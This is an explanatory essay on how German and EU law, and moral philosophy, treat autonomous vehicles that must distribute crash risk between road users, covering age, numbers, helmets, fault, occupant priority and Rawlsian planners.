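The ban on offsetting victims follows a ruling about aircraft. A German statute had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged it. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the judges struck the provision down. They held that the state would be using the deaths of passengers and crew as a means to save others, which treats them as "mere objects" and violates the human dignity that the German constitution protects. They rejected every argument for an exception:

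| Argument for shooting | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| People who board a plane accept this risk | That is a fiction with no basis in reality |
| The passengers will die anyway | Life and dignity have the same protection however little time is left, and nobody can be sure that they will die |
| They have become part of the weapon | This treats people as things |
| Citizens may have to sacrifice themselves for the state | A hijacking does not threaten the state's existence |
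| The state must protect the people on the ground | It may do so only by means that the constitution allows |

In *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the Federal Constitutional Court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because they had chosen to attack and could stop at any time. The court also held that part of the statute void, but only because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. It left open how criminal law should treat somebody who shot down a plane full of passengers anyway.

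The ruling limits what the state may authorise and does not address carmakers. But a statute that required every vehicle to kill one bystander to save two other people would look much like the one the court struck down. The ethics commission noted that constitutional lawyers and philosophers dispute the ruling, but advised legislators to observe it.

### The German clause

In 2021 the German parliament passed an act on autonomous driving, which amended the country's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Section 1e now requires an automated vehicle to have an accident avoidance system that does three things:

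- It aims to prevent and reduce damage.
- If it must damage one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each is, with human life at the top.
- If it must endanger one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The clause still stood in the version of May 2026. Manufacturers have to declare, with binding effect, that their vehicles comply with it.

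Parliament left out much of the commission's Rule 9. The Library of Congress (2021), in its English summary of the clause, gives age, sex and physical and mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, but the statute has no such list. The statute also omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people.

A government decree of June 2022 partly filled the last gap. When a vehicle can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people in traffic or bystanders, it must not treat those people's protection as less important than the occupants'. Kirchmair reports that this became known as the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had announced that the company's automated vehicles would put their owners' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians.

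The decree does not require occupants to die for others, and the commission had also refused to demand this. The commission imagined a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead, which can spare them only by driving over the cliff. A human driver can choose to give up his own life, but if a programmer decides for him, he no longer makes that choice himself, even though it may be the right one. The commission feared that the state would end up prescribing the correct way to die.

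The Road Traffic Act also stops the software from deciding by itself that continuing the journey matters more than obeying a traffic rule. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking the law, it must stop in as safe a place as possible. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human, the technical supervisor, who may approve the manoeuvre if it does not endanger traffic. A vehicle stuck behind a parked van would therefore need the supervisor's approval before illegally crossing a line. The vehicle must also reject any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

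### The European clauses

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval of an ADS in the EU. Three points in its second annex restrict or guide what the software may weigh in an emergency:

| Point | Requirement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1.1 | If a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, no weighting by personal characteristics | "shall not" |
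| 2.1.1.2 | The lives of people outside the vehicle must not rank below those of people inside | "shall not" |
| 2.1.2 | The strategy for avoiding or softening a collision takes account of road users' vulnerability | "should" |

In an emergency, point 2.1.1.2 rules out the selfish planner that Geisslinger and colleagues used for comparison, but it does not forbid a planner from putting outsiders first. A company still could not ignore its passengers altogether, because the regulation also requires the system to minimise risks to them.

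The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, left these points in the second annex unchanged. It changed some definitions and test rules and added an annex on automated valet parking. For now the clauses cover few vehicles. The amended regulation applies only to passenger and goods services in a fixed area or on a fixed route, and to valet parking. Except for valet parking, a company may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year in the EU.

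Under the amendment, valet parking software should rarely have to choose between victims. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The annex gives no minimum height, so the manufacturer has to decide whether to plan for a standing toddler or a crawling baby.

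### Is being a child a personal characteristic?

The ethics commission named age among the forbidden criteria, but children are more vulnerable than adults, and under the EU regulation the software should consider vulnerability. Software that recognises a pedestrian as a child could use this to predict that she may run into the road, estimate how badly a collision would injure her, or count her injury as worse than the same injury to an adult.

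The clauses clearly forbid counting her injury as worse. They probably allow the prediction, which changes the estimated chance of a collision, not how much the person counts. The estimate of injury is harder to classify. Suppose a vehicle must hit either a 30-year-old or an 80-year-old, and the impact would have a 20 per cent chance of killing the younger person and a 40 per cent chance of killing the older one.

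| How the software uses age | Penalty for hitting the 30-year-old | Penalty for hitting the 80-year-old | Who is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (30% assumed for both) | 0.3 | 0.3 | No preference |
| To estimate the chance of death | 0.2 | 0.4 | The 30-year-old |
| To estimate that chance and the years of life lost (50 or 10) | 10 | 4 | The 80-year-old |

Software that counts years of life is weighting people by age. Software that only estimates the chance of death treats every death as equally bad, but it will always steer towards the sturdier person, and physical constitution is on the commission's list. A company could defend the estimate by citing the EU's request to consider vulnerability. But the same annex lists pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, which suggests that "vulnerable" there means lacking a protective shell rather than being frail. On that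 reading, the Munich planner may use separate injury curves for cyclists and car occupants, but no planner may use separate curves for the old and the young. The ban is also worded more strongly ("shall not") than the request ("should").

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the German act never defines personal characteristics, so it does not settle which traits count. Lütge had sat on the ethics commission. Their test case is a vehicle that must hit either a jaywalker or somebody who is obeying the law. They doubt that obeying the law in a given situation is comparable to age or ethnicity, but the act does not rule out treating it as a personal characteristic.

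The answer matters for the Munich planner, whose responsibility principle gives less weight to risks faced by people who helped cause the danger. Its designers could argue that crossing on red is conduct, and that the constitutional court let the state hold hijackers responsible for the consequences of their conduct. The comparison is weak because hijackers are trying to kill people and can call off the attack, while a jaywalker threatens nobody and may not have seen the car. Kriebitz and colleagues want legislators or courts to define the term because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so.

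In 2023 Kirchmair thought that software able to sort potential victims by age, profession or origin was far off and would be a nightmare. Recognising a child by height is much easier than guessing somebody's profession, so age is likely to be the first of these traits to cause a legal dispute.

### May the software count heads?

A planner that minimises total risk automatically takes the number of people into account, because two people in danger add twice as much to the total as one. Neither the German clause nor the European ones mention the number of people.

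The ethics commission came closest to an answer. It argued that a rule that lowers everybody's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including the people it later harms, because nobody knows who the victims will be when a programmer writes the software. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but injures a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

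The condition that everybody benefits equally is demanding. Suppose a vehicle must hit either one person or two who are standing together, and compare a random choice with a rule that spares the larger group:

| Person | Chance of being hit if the choice is random | Chance if the larger group is spared |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the three | 50% | 33% |
| Always with a companion | 50% | 0% |
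| Always alone | 50% | 100% |

Sparing the larger group reduces the average number of victims from 1.5 to 1, which benefits anyone who could be any of the three people. But it increases the risk to a night worker who always walks home alone. It would also tend to favour people in cars over cyclists, who seldom share a bicycle. The rule meets the commission's condition only if everyone is alone about equally often.

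The commission also refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several once an emergency has begun. It made a possible exception for cases where everyone involved is already in danger. If a vehicle cannot stop in front of three people but can steer so that it hits only one of them, doing so seems reasonable. The exception would not cover swerving into a bystander who was safe until then. The members could not agree even on the exception and asked for more research.

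Kirchmair concludes that the German act neither forbids nor requires software to weigh the number of people at risk, which leaves the decision to manufacturers. Most German legal scholars would deny that manufacturers have this choice, because they read the constitution's guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives against one another. Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the act follows this view, given the court's rulings and the commission's report, but they want the legislature to state it clearly. Parliament copied Rule 9's ban on weighing personal characteristics but not its ban on offsetting, which suggests that it avoided the question. The constitution applies in any case, but no court appears to have ruled on what it requires of driving software.

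Kirchmair argues that the aircraft case is a poor guide for driving software. In that case the state's own action would almost certainly have killed the passengers, while driving software compares chances of harm that nobody can predict exactly. Road users also share the same kind of danger every day, unlike the passengers on a hijacked plane and the spectators in a stadium. He therefore starts from the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which in his view neither forbids nor requires sparing the larger group. But he thinks the state's duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when the smaller group is almost certain to die.

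Kirchmair's main precedent is a case about a Moscow theatre where the authorities used gas against hostage-takers, which also affected the hostages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered. When a vehicle hits a bystander to spare a group, the bystander gains nothing, so the precedent better supports risking people's lives to save them than hitting one person to save several others.

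The EU regulation is no clearer. It requires the software to "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users, which Kirchmair notes may or may not include steering towards the smaller group.

### Does the ban apply to ordinary driving?

Planning software also divides risk between road users in ordinary traffic, where nobody has to get hurt. For example, it decides how much room to leave a lorry on one side and a cyclist on the other.

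The wording of the German clause might cover even small differences in risk. The clause refers to unavoidable damage when different interests conflict, such as property and health. When human lives conflict, it uses the word *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment, although Kirchmair's translation has "harm". A vehicle between a lorry and a cyclist cannot avoid slightly endangering somebody. On a literal reading, a planner that passed men more closely than women would therefore break the law each time, even if it never hit anyone. A court might still decide that endangerment means more than the everyday risk of traffic.

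The EU regulation also uses the word "risk", but its bans on weighing personal characteristics and on putting occupants first appear only in the rules for emergency operation, which it defines by events that require prompt action. For ordinary driving, it asks for safe speeds, appropriate distances, anticipation around pedestrians and cyclists, and the highest priority for human life. A company could therefore argue that its vehicles may count a passenger's risk slightly more than a cyclist's in every normal overtaking manoeuvre, as long as they stop doing so when a crash is imminent. Such a modest bias might be allowed, but ignoring the cyclist's risk completely would be hard to reconcile with the priority for human life.

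In practice the ban may apply more widely than its position in the text suggests. A planner with a single cost function uses the same weights before and during an emergency, so its developers would have to remove a forbidden weight altogether. They could write a separate emergency mode instead, but according to Kirchmair, an expert group appointed by the European Commission warned in September 2020 that switching from general risk minimisation to special behaviour for dilemmas might be difficult for vehicles. The group declined to prescribe a solution for every dilemma and recommended involving the public.

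Kirchmair, like Kriebitz and colleagues, recognises that the ethics of driving software is largely about managing risk. Kriebitz and colleagues mention the distance a vehicle keeps from cyclists and lorries, and expect other laws, including those against discrimination, to fill gaps in the German act. Kirchmair thinks rules for software need numbers. He argues that a general duty to reduce harm allows many different outcomes, even if a manufacturer respects all the bans.

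### Outside the European Union

In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule in the United States on dilemma situations. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires automated vehicles to obey traffic law and to reach a "minimal risk condition" if the automated driving system fails, but does not address whom a vehicle should protect. Companies there could still face lawsuits after a crash, but Kirchmair expects them to avoid the subject unless regulation forces them to address it, because no answer to a dilemma helps to sell cars. Under Britain's draft safety principles, automated vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, but this applies more to their overall record than to the choice in a single crash.

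### Do animals count?

Under the German rules, animals rank below people. The ethics commission added that if no person is in danger, a vehicle should protect "highly developed" animals before property, because these animals can suffer.

In May 2026, shortly before the vote on the new UN regulation, an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the interests of animals, proposed an amendment that would have included animals in the regulation's definition of "other road user". According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, since one of its annexes describes their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects.

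The objection about insects is easy to answer, because the definition could be limited to animals above a certain size or to those the commission called highly developed. The other response is incomplete, because a list of animal behaviour helps a vehicle predict what a deer will do and so protects its occupants from a collision, whereas a definition of road users helps determine whose safety counts. Including a dog in that definition without further rules could also conflict with the priority for human life, for instance if the vehicle had to brake hard in front of a motorcyclist to spare the dog.

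The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further at a July meeting in Brussels, so the regulation went to the vote in June without it.

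## Is it ever right to favour one road user over another?

A preference that the law allows may still be wrong. People have proposed five grounds for favouring one road user over another: personal traits, the number of people in danger, how easily a person gets hurt, who caused the danger, and whether a person is inside or outside the vehicle. Most of the debate is about dilemma situations, in which every available manoeuvre will probably harm someone.

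Planning software favours a road user if it gives an injury to that person more weight than the same injury to someone else. Keeping further away from cyclists than from lorries does not by itself favour cyclists. A collision would hurt a cyclist more than a lorry driver, so software that gives everyone's injuries equal weight will also leave the cyclist more room. But software that weights all injuries equally can still treat people unfairly.

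### The rider with the helmet

The philosopher Patrick Lin and the transport researcher Noah Goodall have both discussed an automated vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Suppose hitting the rider with the helmet would have a 40 per cent chance of killing that rider, and hitting the other would have a 60 per cent chance of killing them.

| What the software does | Rider it hits | Average deaths per collision |
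|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | The one with the helmet | 0.4 |
| Ignores helmets | Either, at random | 0.5 |
| Penalises riding without a helmet | The one without | 0.6 |

If a vehicle must hit one of two riders, software that minimises deaths steers towards the one who took more care by wearing a helmet. If neither wore one, the vehicle would be equally likely to hit either, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of dying. If one rider puts on a helmet, the vehicle is certain to hit her, and her chance of dying rises to 40 per cent. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) explains that an algorithm that minimises collective harm may move risk onto better-protected road users because they would suffer fewer injuries. In ordinary traffic, a vehicle using such an algorithm might pass slightly closer to cyclists with helmets than to those without.

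If a car that must hit one of two riders is programmed to hit the one wearing a helmet, because she is more likely to survive, that is unlikely to persuade anyone to leave a helmet at home. Suppose that each year one rider in a thousand has an ordinary crash and one in a million is in a collision where the car must choose. Per million riders, helmets would then prevent 200 deaths in ordinary crashes and cause 0.1 in the collisions involving a choice. The objection to the policy is that it unfairly endangers the careful rider because she was careful, and benefits the careless one. Ignoring helmets removes that unfairness but causes one extra death in every ten such collisions, which is a small number in total if the collisions are this rare. Aiming at the rider without a helmet would cause more deaths and impose a severe penalty for something that is legal in many places.

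The same reasoning seems to count against the usual priority for pedestrians and cyclists. Google's car avoided them first, then other vehicles, then fixed objects, according to a law firm's 2016 post on LexBlog. If it is unfair to move risk onto a rider because she has a helmet, it might also be unfair to move risk onto drivers because their cars protect them. But a helmet endangers nobody else, whereas a car's weight and speed endanger the cyclist. Asking people in cars to accept a little more risk makes them bear some of the danger they bring to the road.

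### When is a preference discrimination?

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, distinguishes unequal treatment, which may be harmless, from discrimination, which he defines as wrongful unequal treatment, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition leaves open what makes unequal treatment wrongful, and philosophers disagree about that. Hölzer is a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving.

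Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong when it is disrespectful, for example when it gives some people's interests less weight than they deserve. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen focuses instead on the harm to the people it leaves worse off, and on whether they bear an unfair burden. Lin worries that software that decides whom to crash into resembles a weapon's targeting system, because it selects a person by their features and steers towards them.

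| Preference | Disrespect? | Unfair burden? | Person as target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit an unemployed person to spare a doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hit the rider with the helmet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leave cyclists more room than cars | No | No, if drivers' extra risk is small | No |

The helmet case shows how these accounts differ. A programmer who minimises deaths has no contempt for careful riders, so disrespect cannot explain what is wrong. The targeting account can, but it may rule out too much, since a vehicle that must hit one of two people will hit somebody whichever path it takes. It is a better reason to ignore people's characteristics when choosing a path than to avoid choosing at all. The idea of an unfair burden fits all three examples, though it depends on a view about which burdens are fair.

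### Age and social status

Among personal traits, age has the strongest case for being used to decide whom to save. The health economist Alan Williams argued that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of life, so somebody who has not yet had one has a stronger claim to be saved. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young could treat people equally over their whole lives, unlike a rule that favours one sex or ethnicity. Favouring the young would also save more years of life.

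But this defence assumes that people live under the same rule from birth. Somebody who is 80 when automated vehicles arrive would be disadvantaged by the rule without having been protected by it in youth. A vehicle would also need data on people's ages, or on a fuller measure such as the quality-adjusted life years that health services use. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a scenario in which people have to carry devices that broadcast their scores, and warns of the social harm.

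In a 2025 book, Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo read Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy as forbidding any distinction by personal features, whereas utilitarians would favour the young. Kirchmair and Paulo use human rights to decide between these views, and argue that the right to equality rules out favouring people by age. Hölzer, who reviews the book, doubts that this adds an independent reason, since the right to equality may only restate the Kantian view with more legal authority.

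The case for favouring people by social status is weaker. Some emergency plans treat medical staff first because they might save other people later, but hospital staff can go back to treating patients in the same emergency. A vehicle that spared a passing doctor would favour a profession on the slim chance that doing so helped somebody.

### The number of people

The philosopher John Taurek denied in 1977 that anyone has a duty to save more people rather than fewer. He thought it permissible to give a group of five and a single person equal chances. He argued that no one suffers five deaths, and that each person stands to lose one life, which matters as much to the single person as to any of the five. *Don't Count on Taurek* defends the opposite view. In a well-known reply, T. M. Scanlon argues that if tossing a coin is fair between one person and another, and we still toss it after a second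 person joins one side, her presence has made no difference, as if her life did not count.

Scanlon's reply shows why numbers should count when a rescuer can help only one group, but not that a vehicle may kill one person to save several. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, recalls two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the first, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In the second, a surgeon can kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Most people think the driver may steer away from the five but the surgeon may not operate, although the numbers are the same. Foot argues that the cases differ because the driver will kill somebody either way, while the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

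Keeling gives a driving example in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle can either brake, in which case he will slide into the crowd and kill several people, or accelerate into him, which will kill him but deflect the skid. A planner that only minimises deaths would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the vehicle is permitted to brake, because a duty to ram him would be too demanding.

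Kirchmair and Paulo reach a similar verdict about an empty car whose brakes have failed in front of five pedestrians. They think it would be wrong to send a small automated vehicle with one passenger into its path, but they allow a vehicle to swerve away from a larger group. Hölzer finds the basis for this distinction weak, because philosophers have never agreed on why diverting the danger is acceptable and sacrificing the passenger is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, argued in 1985 that a bystander may divert the trolley, but retracted that view in 2008.

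The case for harming the fewest people is therefore strongest when the automated vehicle itself endangers both groups, like the tram driver in Foot's example, and much weaker when the vehicle could stay out of an accident that others are having.

### The jaywalker

*According to Whose Morals?* (2025), an article from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, describes a motorcyclist who runs a red light and collides with an automated vehicle. It seems wrong for the vehicle to save him by hitting an innocent cyclist. Hölzer adds that most road dilemmas would begin with somebody breaking the law, and finds it questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against those of the people who caused the danger. Unlike age or sex, obeying traffic law is a choice, so a rule based on fault gives people some control over their risk.

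The argument against giving less protection to pedestrians who break the rules is that crossing in the wrong place deserves a fine at most. Software can also hardly tell who is to blame, which is already a problem for the Munich planner's responsibility principle.

Both arguments have force if fault counts only as a reason not to move danger onto somebody else. Suppose a vehicle that stays in its lane and brakes has a 30 per cent chance of killing a jaywalker, and one that swerves has a 20 per cent chance of killing a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. A planner that minimises expected deaths will swerve. One that discounts the jaywalker's risk by more than a third will brake instead, which avoids endangering the cyclist because of the jaywalker's mistake. If the other lane is empty, even a planner with a large discount should swerve, because the jaywalker's life still counts and swerving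 endangers nobody else.

### Leben's rule for the worst-off

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule that does not add up harm at all. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, asks what self-interested people would agree to if they bargained from a fair position. The idea comes from Rawls, the source of the Munich planner's worst-off principle, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls argued that they would protect whoever ends up worst off, a principle called maximin. For a vehicle, the procedure has four steps:

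1. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. Find the lowest chance under each manoeuvre.
3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If manoeuvres tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If everything ties, choose at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions works through an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. The vehicle can either brake, which would not stop it from hitting them, or swerve into a wall.

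| | Passenger's survival | Each pedestrian's survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The rule chooses braking because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the vehicle brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, although braking can be expected to kill nearly three more people. It would still choose braking if there were forty pedestrians. If the pedestrians' lowest chance were 0.01 and the passenger's 0.05, the vehicle would swerve. The choice between the passenger and the pedestrians therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is probably smaller than the error in any real estimate.

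Geoff Keeling replied to Leben in 2018, arguing that there is reason to reject the Maximin rule. Part of his reply concerns what self-interested people would choose, which Leben's own example can illustrate. Someone equally likely to be any of the five people has a 76 per cent chance of dying if the vehicle brakes (3.81 divided by 5) and a 21 per cent chance if it swerves. If she cared only about her own survival, she would choose swerving. Maximin rules this out because it is based only on the worst position, however unlikely she is to occupy it.

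The economist John Harsanyi had made a similar objection to Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, from 1975. Somebody in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago to take the better job. The worst outcome of that choice is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York, no matter how safe flying is.

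Leben answers that the veil is thick and hides almost everything people know about themselves. Rawls, too, thought maximin suited choices in which people cannot estimate probabilities. But Leben's rule uses probabilities of survival, so it is hard to see why the people behind the veil should ignore their chances of being the passenger or a pedestrian.

Step 4 also needs a more exact definition. Suppose the passenger would have a 0.05 chance of survival if the vehicle swerved into the wall, and each of the four pedestrians would have the same chance if it braked and hit them. If the software sets aside every 0.05, only values of 0.99 remain for both options, so it chooses at random between one probable death and four. If it sets aside one person at a time, the lowest remaining chance is 0.05 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, so it swerves and saves the four. A programmer could easily choose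 between these two methods by accident.

The rule has the same problem with helmets. A rider with a helmet has a 0.6 chance of surviving a collision and a rider without one has a 0.4 chance, so the vehicle again hits the more careful rider. Leben accepts that his rule could reward people for being fragile, but he expects such dilemmas to be too rare to change how people behave.

### Ethical valence theory

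Evans and colleagues proposed a more flexible approach in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). In their ethical valence theory, every road user has a claim on how the vehicle behaves. The strength of the claim depends on the harm the person faces and on their "valence", or how much that kind of road user matters in the decision. The designer gives the vehicle a moral profile, which determines how it balances its occupants' claims against other people's. One profile favours the person with the strongest claim unless this would put the occupants in severe danger.

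In a simplified example with invented numbers, a person's claim is their expected harm multiplied by their valence. If the vehicle brakes, a cyclist faces an expected harm of 0.4, and if it swerves, an occupant faces 0.5. With equal valences, the vehicle brakes. If the cyclist's valence is 1.5 times the occupant's, her claim rises to 0.6 and the vehicle swerves. If the profile also caps occupants' expected harm at 0.45, the vehicle brakes instead.

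*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) combines such weights with a rule from Rawls. The planner minimises the largest weighted harm, provided that everyone else's expected harm stays below a danger threshold. The threshold might correspond to a certain probability of serious injury, but setting it would require detailed crash data, most of which is privately held. In some situations, no manoeuvre keeps everyone below the threshold.

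The valences can also fix the helmet problem. If both riders have the same valence, the vehicle hits the one with the helmet. If the helmeted rider's valence is exactly 1.5 times the other's, their claims are equal (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6), and above that ratio the vehicle hits the rider without a helmet. But the theory does not determine which valences are right, and a designer could just as easily assign them by age or income. Evans and colleagues offer a way to compute the results of different moral positions and check whether people find them acceptable; they do not aim to say what morality requires. Their theory is useful for stating a preference clearly, but the justification for that preference has to come from elsewhere.

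Each theory goes wrong on its own, and so do simple prohibitions. Goodall's 2014 paper *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a vehicle that must never harm a human and therefore does not brake before a collision, because braking would give its occupants whiplash. Goodall expects vehicles to need a combination of approaches and points to radiation protection, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has analysed. Any exposure to radiation needs a justification, total exposure should be as low as is reasonable, and no individual may receive more than a fixed dose. A planner that minimises total risk within an individual limit, like the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, would follow a similar pattern without ranking people.

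### Should a car protect its own passengers first?

At the Paris motor show in October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that if one person can certainly be saved, the car should save that person, meaning the one inside. He reasoned that if the car were sacrificed, no one could be sure what would then happen to the people outside. After an outcry, the parent company Daimler said that the magazine had misquoted him, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. The idea is still known as the "Mercedes rule", and German law now forbids it.

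Von Hugo's argument is about probability. If the software is less likely to save the pedestrian than the occupants, an ordinary risk calculation already accounts for that, so there is no need to favour occupants. The calculation may well favour the pedestrian, since seat belts and airbags protect people inside the car. Suppose swerving into a barrier gives the passenger a 5 per cent chance of dying, and staying on course gives a pedestrian a 50 per cent chance. To stay on course, the planner would have to weight the passenger's life more than ten times as heavily as the pedestrian's.

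A second argument, which Keeling mentions, is that manufacturers may have a special obligation to protect passengers because they are customers, much as doctors owe more to their own patients than to strangers. But a doctor may not injure a stranger to help a patient, and a bodyguard may step in front of a client but may not push a bystander there. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that companies must distribute risk fairly and so may not systematically put their own occupants ahead of people in other vehicles. The duty to customers does give a company good reason to fit better airbags, which protect passengers without putting anyone else at greater risk.

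Companies could also argue that people will refuse to buy vehicles that do not protect them, and that more people will then die in cars with human drivers. This prediction about sales is weaker for robotaxis, whose passengers choose a ride rather than a car. Even if it is correct, it excuses favouring occupants only while buyers insist on it.

The opposing argument is that people who create a danger should bear it. The passenger benefits from travelling in a 1.5-tonne machine, while the pedestrian threatens nobody. This argument is weaker when the pedestrian caused the emergency, or when the passenger is a child or cannot travel any other way. *According to Whose Morals?* also reports a concern that companies do not share the "mutual vulnerability" of human drivers. A driver who swerves to save herself is also in danger, but nobody at a company's head office is endangered when it programs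 cars to protect its customers.

The duty to customers does not justify giving occupants extra weight. The argument about who creates the danger justifies giving them slightly less weight in most cases, but not always sacrificing them. Equal weight is a reasonable starting point, with people outside the car favoured when the risks are close.

### Are dilemma situations a myth?

Many engineers regard the discussion as a distraction. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) reported that Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said its cars had driven millions of miles without coming close to having to choose between road users. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, called the dilemma a myth and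 thought an automated vehicle could, in theory, always prevent an accident. The article was openly doubtful, and rightly so, because a vehicle waiting at a red light cannot stop a lorry from running into it.

Rarity is not enough reason to dismiss dilemmas about which road user to favour. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If automated vehicles did all that driving, one dilemma per 12 billion miles would still mean 1,000 a year.

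The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a better argument, which Keeling summarises. A vehicle moving slowly enough to choose can usually stop, while one moving too fast to stop may not have enough control to choose. A rough calculation supports this for driving in towns. The table assumes a dry road, a response time of 0.3 seconds, braking at 7 m/s², and a 2-metre swerve with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s².

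| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve clear |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 18 m | 17 m |
| 100 km/h | 63 m | 33 m |

At 30 km/h, swerving never helps if braking would not. At 50 km/h, it helps in such cases only if the obstacle appears within a range of distances about one metre long. At 100 km/h, that range is 30 metres long, so vehicles on fast roads may sometimes have a choice if they stay under control.

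In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" and argues that everyday traffic, such as pedestrian crossings and left turns, raises harder questions. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that trolley cases leave out who is responsible for the danger, and that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that the thought experiment obscures how self-driving cars work, since their decisions depend on many overlapping probabilities.

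Keeling replies that trolley cases are useful even if such dilemmas never happen. Physicists use the ideal gas law although no gas is ideal, because it isolates how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Similarly, a trolley case removes uncertainty to isolate one moral difference. A planner still needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be, whatever its probability, and trolley cases help to provide one.

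Keeling's skidding motorcyclist can illustrate this if we add risk. Suppose that, if the vehicle brakes, there is a 30 per cent chance that he will slide into the crowd and kill five people. Ramming him causes fewer expected deaths, one compared with 1.5 for braking. But if killing someone counts twice as much as letting someone die, ramming counts as two deaths, and the vehicle should brake. The judgement that killing is worse comes from cases with certain outcomes, but here it changes the decision in an uncertain one.

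This answers Nyholm and Smids's point about certainty, but it also shows the limits of trolley cases. They may persuade us that killing is worse than letting die, but they don't establish how much worse, and a planner needs a number. The distinction also matters less in ordinary traffic, where the vehicle itself creates most of the risk it distributes among road users. Vulnerability and fault come up far more often, such as when a vehicle overtakes a cyclist or approaches someone about to cross on red.

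Keeling concedes that trolley cases are a poor basis for a vehicle's instructions. A vehicle cannot determine for certain how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival, and neural networks do not follow explicit rules of this kind. He considers this a decisive objection to using a rule like Leben's as the software's decision procedure. He wants philosophers to work out which features of an action matter morally, and engineers to take these into account during design.

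### Brake by default?

Hölzer draws a more practical conclusion, that vehicles should brake in an emergency and not swerve. A swerve exposes people in the next lane to a danger they were not in, and they may react in ways the software cannot predict. Leaving the road adds the risk of rolling over or hitting an obstacle. He points to the UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which allow a vehicle to evade only on three conditions:

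- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and everyone else.
- It does not cause a collision with another road user in the vehicle's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Braking by default would also avoid most of the preferences in dispute, since the software would not have to compare people. This is a great practical advantage because, as Hölzer notes, vehicles cannot reliably detect age, sex or status, or even always count the people in front of them. His employer would benefit from a rule that is easy to build and to defend in court, although he says the views are his own. His argument depends on the physics of braking, which mostly supports it at city speeds.

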